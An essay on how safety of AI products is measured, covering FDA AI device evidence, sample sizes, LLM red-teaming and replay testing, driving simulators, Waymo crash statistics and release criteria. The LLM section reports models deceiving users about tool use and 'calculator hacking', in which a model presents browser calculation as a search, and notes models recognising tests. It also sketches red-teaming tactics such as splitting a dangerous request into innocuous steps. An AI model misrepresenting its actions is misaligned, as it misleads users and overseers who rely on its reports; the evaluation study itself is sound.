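Few devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). For 218 devices they stated that there had been no such study, and for 180 they contained no information on whether there had been one.

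Even where there was a study, its design was often unclear. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The documents did not specify the design of the other 259. Only 145 gave results by sex and 117 by age. Devices that their makers later recalled were less likely to have a reported study.

The review covers what the FDA publishes, and manufacturers may have submitted more evidence. But that evidence doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy a device unless the hospital can see it. The hospital needs to know which patients and scanners the study included, and it will often have to run its own test.

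In a more recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life, while most measured diagnostic accuracy.

These figures are probably too low, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries. Their table lists no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the United States, so they appear to have missed MASAI, even though it tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared product. A few such omissions probably don't change the broader conclusion, since they would have to have missed hundreds of trials for outcome testing to be routine.

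### How many cases are enough

Suppose software that reads scans finds 95 of 100 tumours. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but testing it on another 100 patients with tumours would probably produce a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so a hospital could plausibly find that the software misses one tumour in ten.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 patients were under 40, and the software found all ten of their tumours. A sensitivity of 100% looks excellent. But when a tool finds all *n* cases, the lower end of the interval, *L*, is the value for which

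*L*<sup>n</sup> = 0.025

For ten cases, *L* is about 69%. A tool that misses almost a third of young patients' tumours would still find all ten in about one of every 40 such tests, so a perfect score does not rule out a serious weakness in this group.

Raising the lower limit to 90% requires 36 tumours from that group with none missed. In a screening programme like MASAI's, with about eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 36 tumours requires screening around 4,500 women from the group. If the group makes up 5% of participants, the whole study needs about 90,000 women.

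Stored cases are useful despite their limits because researchers can search the archives of several hospitals for 36 tumours in young patients, whereas in a prospective study they have to wait for those cases to appear. A sensible maker might use the archives to check small groups and a smaller prospective study to see how doctors behave. Specificity is usually easier to measure because healthy patients are plentiful.

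### Red-teaming and user studies for hosted models

A hosted model has so many uses that its developer has to choose which uses and which kinds of misuse to test. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model cause harm in their own field. A biologist might ask for help with a dangerous experiment in many small steps, each of which looks harmless. A fraud investigator might pose as a bank employee. These specialists know what to ask and can judge whether the answer would really help a criminal.

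A successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible but does not show how often it will occur, because red-teamers pick the hardest requests they can think of. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on their skill, time and access.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. Like a regression suite, such a comparison mostly covers known weaknesses, so red-teamers should test each release afresh.

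Developers run user studies to find more ordinary failures. For example, the chat assistant that must tell anyone with heart attack symptoms to call emergency services might pass all its tests because every test prompt described the symptoms clearly. In a user study, the developer could give 200 volunteers a story about a sick relative and let half of them consult the assistant while the rest use whatever they normally would. Some volunteers might mention tiredness and leave out the chest pain. Others might get the right advice and not follow it. The developer would then compare what the two groups decided to do, because correct advice doesn't help if the user doesn't act on it.

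IMDRF recommends much the same for medical devices, including checking that users understand the output and recognise the product's limitations. Scale makes this difficult for a hosted model. A study of medical questions reveals little about how people use the same model for legal advice, and volunteers in a simulated emergency are calmer than people in a real one.

### Replaying past conversations

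A provider with an earlier model in service can also test the new model on what people asked the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated system searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the familiar ones. The resulting rates are forecasts of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the team can check them later by running the same count on real conversations.

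The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

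Across these releases, the typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

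However, replay did little better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, replay was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A faithful replay would have matched the real rates, but this one did not, which pointed to differences between the replay software and the live product.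 They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

However, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they checked.

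A close match between the forecast and the rate measured after release is also weaker evidence of the true rate of misbehaviour than it seems, because the same grading model counts violations before and after release. If it misses half of them both times, the two figures will match but both will be too low.

Replay has an advantage over artificial tests because models can sometimes tell a test from real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

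Testing a new model on past conversations is much less useful for rare failures than for common ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If a new model can do something the old one could not, past users will not have asked for it.

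AI agents are harder to replay because an unreleased agent with access to real systems could do damage during the test, such as deleting a customer's files. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the software tools' replies, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the code and records of earlier tool replies, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

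Outsiders can try a less accurate version of this forecasting with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

### Checking a driving simulator against the road

Developers of driving systems can check a simulator much as OpenAI checked its replay. They take a recorded drive, rebuild the road and traffic in the simulator, and run the same version of the driving software. If the real car began braking 40 metres before a pedestrian and the simulated car begins at 46, something is wrong with the simulation. For instance, the simulated camera images may be too clean.

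To find the cause, engineers check each part of the simulation separately. They compare simulated camera and radar signals with recordings of the same scene, and simulated stopping distances with test-track measurements in wet and dry conditions. For traffic, they compare simulated and real distributions of driver behavior, such as the gaps drivers leave and how often they brake hard. As with any test data, they should hold back some of the recordings until the end.

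High average agreement between a simulator and track tests can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a team repeats 200 track tests in its simulator. The real car fails ten of them, while the simulated car fails only four of those ten and passes everything else. The simulator agrees with the track in 97% of tests but misses six of the ten failures, so a team that used it to look for dangerous situations would overlook most of them.

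Recorded drives also can't show how other road users would react to new software. If the new software stops the car where the old software kept going, a recorded cyclist behind it will carry on and ride into it. Engineers therefore have to simulate the cyclist's reaction, but the recording contains no real reaction to compare it with. They can only check whether simulated cyclists behave like real ones in similar situations.

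Developers also have to validate the simulator for each set of conditions in which they plan to use it. Good agreement with real driving on dry roads by day doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in rain at night. Simulated serious crashes are the hardest to check because a developer may have few or no real ones to compare them with. Engineers can compare near misses instead, but they then have to assume that near misses turn into crashes as often in the simulator as on the road.

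## How much use it takes to show that serious harm is rare

A clean safety record is stronger evidence when it covers more use. A robotaxi company that has driven a million miles without killing anyone has learned almost nothing about its death rate. Human drivers in the United States average more than 90 million miles per death, so even a company whose cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers would probably have no deaths after one million miles.

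### The zero-event bound

Suppose harmful events happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per unit of use. The number of events in N units then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none at all is e<sup>−λN</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for λ:

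e<sup>−λN</sup> = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N units of use without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/N. A hospital whose software has read 3,000 scans without a serious error can rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, but not a rate of one in 2,000.

The formula assumes that someone notices every event. If only a share *d* of events is noticed, the limit becomes 3/(*d*N). This matters most for hosted models, which accumulate use very quickly but whose harms often leave no record. After 30 million conversations with no reported case of some harm, a provider might claim a rate below one in ten million. If users report only one case in ten, the provider can claim only a rate below one in a million.

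Deaths involving cars rarely go unnoticed, so the difficulty is driving enough miles to show that they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing 3 by the American rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it.

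A single death raises the requirement. The company then needs enough miles that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. Writing *m* for the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the condition is

e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 4.74, or about 435 million miles. The same method works for higher counts.

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate (*m*) | Miles needed |
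|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A company should choose in advance which row it will test against. If it checks at 275 million miles and, after a death, continues to 435 million and checks again, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has about a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, since it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly affects the 11 billion figure,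 since the fleet would have about 99 deaths by then, but it matters for larger improvements. By the exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with an 80% lower death rate has an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allows two deaths. Large improvements therefore take far fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's fleet is now far larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's latest figures as of late November 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts the total through December 2025 at 170.7 million, so the cars drove roughly 100 million miles in six months.

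For each kind of crash, Waymo publishes the percentage reduction compared with human drivers and how many fewer crashes that represents. Readers can calculate the crash counts from these two figures. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a 94.8% reduction, so human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.948) and Waymo had about 3.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
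|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

A count of three is so small that chance alone could have made it one or seven. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the figure of 58 is right.

Results for single cities can be misleading. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The same 100% reduction is much better evidence for Los Angeles, where about ten crashes were expected and none occurred.

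Waymo's advantage over human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. They would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. Careful driving can't prevent every front-to-rear crash, because another driver can hit a stopped car from behind.

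### Building the human baseline

The figure of 58 is an estimate that depends on several choices. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, then limits the data to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

Waymo then corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for "any reported injury". The correction uses a national estimate, which may not fit each city, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

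Crash rates also depend on where people drive. A city might have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If its residents do a fifth of their driving downtown, the citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi service that does 70% of its driving downtown and has three crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than the average driver. But human drivers with the same mix of streets would have had 4.8, so the robotaxis' crash rate is more than a third lower. Waymo reweights its baseline this way, area by area.

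The baseline also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then has a collision has done as well as they did, but its crash rate would look twice as high as theirs if the baseline were one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles can also raise Waymo's rate. In November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, a car struck a Waymo stopped at a Phoenix intersection and pushed it into a second one, so a single crash added two vehicles to Waymo's count.

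Waymo still can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Its baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right baseline for asking whether the roads have become safer, but a lower standard than most people would set for a professional driver. Waymo would like to compare itself with taxis or with sober drivers, but says nobody publishes mileage for those groups.

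### Objections to Waymo's analysis

An obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. Waymo replies that anyone can repeat its analysis. Its crash counts come from reports it must file under federal rules, and it publishes each report's identifier, the mileage by area and the data behind the baseline. Its methods have also been peer reviewed. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they have no independent record of the miles, and Waymo writes the crash descriptions.

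The exclusions limit what the result covers. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so a 95% reduction on city streets doesn't show how safe its cars are at 65 miles per hour. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data leave out uninvolved vehicles too. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and caused two other cars to collide, the comparison would not include that crash.

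A more awkward problem is that the 271.3 million miles combine every version of the software that Waymo has run without a driver. Suppose the newest version had driven 5 million of those miles with three times the usual rate of injury crashes. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, which nobody would notice. Jang, who writes about how insurers should price robotaxis, treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk. Any one city provides so little data that his model gives its record a weight of only 12% to 46% in estimating that city's crash rate, with the rest coming from elsewhere, and there is even less data for one version in one city.

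Waymo answers that researchers have long pooled data in this way, even across manufacturers, when studying features such as automatic braking. It adds, correctly, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, which allows a rough check of recent performance. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, with data through December 2025, also implies three serious-injury crashes, so the next 100 million miles apparently added none, compared with about 21 expected for human drivers. However, Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it has not yet obtained the police report, so some recent crashes may still be added to the count.

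By the zero-event bound, a single version of Waymo's software would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. At the fleet's recent pace, that would take under four weeks if every car ran the same version. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about eight months, and Waymo may well have replaced the version by then. Comparing two versions during a partial release is quicker, but only for common events.

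### Analyses from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. They disregarded the vehicles' expensive sensors and the companies' fame. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met or might have met that standard for reporting.

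On this measure, Waymo had 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. It rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended it 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Judging whether a crash was worth reporting to the police is subjective, and the operators' descriptions omit a lot. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the same federal reports. The model classified 47% of the crashes that involved a police agency as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the operator's description didn't mention the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the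 other one, but the model, influenced by the descriptions, assigned it that role in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same text. Even if Teoh and colleagues had missed enough crashes to raise Waymo's total by half, its rate would still be about 53% below the human rate.

In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends partly on the human baseline. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27, less than a fifth as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. The crash rate for Waymo's cars also differs between the two analyses, because IIHS left out minor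 crashes. Both reductions are large, at 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the IIHS one.

Teoh and colleagues also point to a bias that would make any robotaxi look safer than it is. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Across all operators, Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of human crashes and 28% of driverless ones, but in 44% of driverless crashes in which the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injuries. I think this is the best single reason to believe that the cars crash less.

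Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Jang reports in the insurance paper that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, reductions of 88% and 92% relative to human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent car models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference.

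The study was not fully independent, however. Waymo describes the work as a collaboration, and three of the six people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million miles, also wrote one of Waymo's own crash-rate papers. IIHS is more independent of Waymo, but it also had to get the mileage from the company. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can run the same comparison on them.

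### Too few deaths to compare

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025, in a crash involving an empty Waymo that had stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* judged that Waymo was not at fault. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. A former adviser to Waymo thought the company was apparently not to blame for that crash either.

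Crashes that weren't the automated vehicle's fault still count in the comparison, because the human baseline also includes blameless drivers. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision that kills one person can add two or three to the total.

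At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had only two, that looks like a reduction of two-thirds. But a fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A third death would move the result further from that threshold. The comparison is also crude, because the IIHS rate isn't weighted to match the streets where Waymo drives. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower roads tend to be less deadly.

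Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, and it does not report deaths separately. The evidence on injuries makes it likely that its cars are much less deadly than human drivers, but the data on deaths alone can't yet show this.

### What can partly replace miles

When a harm is too rare to count, developers look for something more common that predicts it. Each substitute relies on an assumption that developers can only partly check.

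Near misses are far more common than collisions. A fleet might record a thousand stops with less than a second to spare for every collision, so a developer could spot a change in the near-miss rate within days. But estimating crashes from near misses requires knowing how often one turns into a crash, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for a computer. A robotaxi that reacts faster can avoid crashing in closer calls. It might also brake so hard to avoid the car in front that the car behind hits it, in which case a drop in front collisions would come with a rise in rear ones.

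Milder harms are a more direct proxy for severe harm, but using them this way assumes that severe harm remains a fixed share of all harm. Waymo's record gives reason for caution about that assumption. In its human baseline, about 6% of injury crashes are serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were, so the proxy made the cars look more dangerous than they were.

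For deaths, the error may be in the other direction. Roughly one in ten of the serious crashes with human drivers is fatal. At that rate, we would expect 0.3 fatal crashes among Waymo's three serious ones, but there were at least two. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so both should be among the three, provided Waymo had the police reports. Two fatal crashes are far too few to establish a new ratio, and other people seem to have been responsible for both. Still, using serious injuries to predict deaths would have given a number too low by a factor of six or more.

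When a simulator makes rare mistakes more common, as TeraSim does, the developer has to scale the results down. Suppose real drivers run a red light at one crossing in 100,000 and simulated drivers at one in 100, which is 1,000 times as often. Each simulated crash then counts as a thousandth of a real crash. If the robotaxi crashes 50 times in a million simulated crossings, the estimate is 0.05 crashes per million real crossings. Getting that estimate from real driving would take hundreds of millions of crossings.

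The weighting is only as accurate as the assumed frequency. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the developer thinks, the true crash rate from this cause is twice the estimate.

Starting from real crashes avoids some of this guesswork. Waymo's *replaying real life* (2021) simulated the company's software in place of the drivers in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging and concern deaths directly, which the road data can't yet do. But they assume that the other driver would have behaved much the same with a Waymo nearby.

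Replays of human crashes also test only the ways in which human drivers kill people. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them along the road. A developer could have replayed ten years of human crashes in Chandler without finding out that its car might drag someone.

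## How developers and regulators decide that a product may be released

A robotaxi company deciding whether to approve a release has test scores, simulated crash rates, records from earlier versions and a list of unfixed bugs. These come in different units, and none is enough to decide the question alone. The company needs a method for reaching a decision from this evidence, and a regulator needs a way to check the company's reasoning.

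### A small safety case

A safety case links the evidence to the decision through an argument that other people can inspect. Take the driving system that avoided a stopped fire engine in 1,988 of 2,000 simulated approaches, with all 12 collisions in heavy rain at night. Suppose its maker excludes those conditions from the operational design domain. The safety case for this one hazard might look like this:

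| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this city, the car will hit a stopped fire engine less than once per 10 million miles |
| Argument | The car does not drive in heavy rain at night. In other conditions it meets a stopped fire engine about once every 20,000 miles and almost always avoids it. The simulator is realistic enough to show how often it fails |
| Evidence | No collisions in the other 1,880 simulated approaches; fleet records of encounters with fire engines; a comparison of the simulator with track tests |

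With no failures in 1,880 approaches, the zero-event bound puts the failure rate below 3/1,880, or 0.16%. At one encounter every 20,000 miles, that is less than one collision per 12.5 million miles, so the claim holds.

Writing out the argument also exposes gaps. None of the evidence shows that the car can recognise heavy rain and get off the road when a storm starts mid-journey. The company also excluded rainy nights after seeing where the car had failed, so it should repeat the test with fresh approaches.

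The limit of one collision per 10 million miles is the acceptance criterion. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) reports that safety standards distinguish this criterion from the validation target, the result that would show the product meets it. Here the target would be 1,500 clean approaches. Without a criterion set in advance, the company could have run the tests, arrived at one collision per 12.5 million miles and declared that safe enough. A criterion of one per 20 million miles would have required 3,000 clean approaches. Tests can't determine which criterion is right, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

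Regulators have started to build rules around safety cases. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to a meeting record from GlobalAutoRegs. This gives manufacturers more freedom to choose their evidence but makes it harder for regulators to judge.

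### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
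| Engineering | System safety | How faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and whether the safeguards work |
| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Which requirements lack a passing test, and how much risk that leaves |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human, when someone else creates a conflict |
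| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, including near fast roads |
| | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
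| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every reported bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| | Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved, on time, every risk above "very low" |
| | Field safety | Whether staff are watching for new hazards on the road and can suspend the service |

Waymo doesn't add its release criteria into one score. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number. If a new release cut predicted injury crashes by 10% but doubled the number of cars stranded near motorways, Waymo would need to know how many injuries a stranded car causes to combine the two. The criteria also overlap, so a sum could count one crash with a cyclist several times. Some criteria measure whether staff have finished a process, and there is no obvious way to convert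 that into a number of crashes.

Reviewers weigh the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a product is released, although single events have blocked releases.

Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes its targets for the Safety Board to approve. The owners later report on the release, and a steering committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release.

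The board can also approve a release with conditions on weather, mileage, cities or the pace of the rollout. If the rate of serious crashes might be from 0.05 to 0.2 per million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2 while the company learns more about the rate.

The 2025 paper gives no numerical thresholds. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure before they can set minimum standards. This is a fair reason not to propose industry-wide limits, but a weaker reason for omitting Waymo's own. Waymo has explained elsewhere how it sets some of its targets, but the twelve criteria include a count of stranded cars without stating how many Waymo would tolerate. Readers also have to trust that the company fixed its targets before seeing the results.

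### BMW's risk budget

BMW calculates a total. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when asked.

The acceptance criterion is

*k* × λ<sub>system</sub> < λ<sub>human</sub>

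where λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving and *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. The system has to meet this condition three times: for all injuries, for severe and fatal ones, and for deaths alone. In the paper's made-up example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to cause fewer than 75.

Engineers then estimate how much of this budget each hazard uses:

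injury rate = rate of the situation × chance of a wrong reaction × chance of a collision × chance of injury

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 100 hours, and the system brakes too late in one of every 100,000 of these cut-ins. Half of those failures lead to a collision, and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury. That comes to 0.5 severe injuries per billion hours, less than 1% of the budget. If the total for all hazards meets the criterion, BMW's framework allows release.

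Estimating a car's risk from tests of its components takes far less data than testing the whole car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

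The saving depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If something such as thick spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often as calculated, and testing 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem. The framework includes a later analysis of such shared causes, but engineers have to think of them or find them in the data.

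BMW's total excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. It also excludes software bugs, because there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. BMW relies on established development standards for these instead. The total is probably more manageable for BMW than it would be for Waymo, since a slow motorway queue involves far fewer kinds of hazard than a city.

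### The FDA's three routes

BMW uses the human driver as its baseline. A regulator can instead require a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists this rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, as an alternative. The FDA's 510(k) route works in much the same way.

A 510(k) reviewer first asks whether the new device has the same intended use as an earlier device. If it does, the reviewer asks whether any differences in technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they don't, the maker still has to show that the new device performs as well as the earlier one. Once the FDA has authorised a novel device through the De Novo route, makers of later devices can compare their own devices to it in a 510(k).

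The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA must refuse approval if the maker's manufacturing methods or facilities break the agency's quality rules, whereas it can withhold a 510(k) clearance for breaking those rules only if the violation is likely to pose a serious risk to health.

AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list through 2025 were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* gives an earlier count of 1,247 devices, of which 36 went through the De Novo pathway and only 16 had premarket approval.

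Approving each product by comparing it with its predecessor can let performance decline slowly. Suppose reviewers accept a scan reader whose sensitivity, the share of tumours it finds, is two percentage points lower than that of the one before it. Five such approvals in a row could lower sensitivity from 95% to 85%. A careful reviewer might notice the decline, but the comparison itself doesn't prevent it.

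### Approving updates in advance

In 2022, Congress allowed plans for future changes, called predetermined change control plans. The FDA approves the changes together with the tests they must pass, as it explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan describes the changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change.

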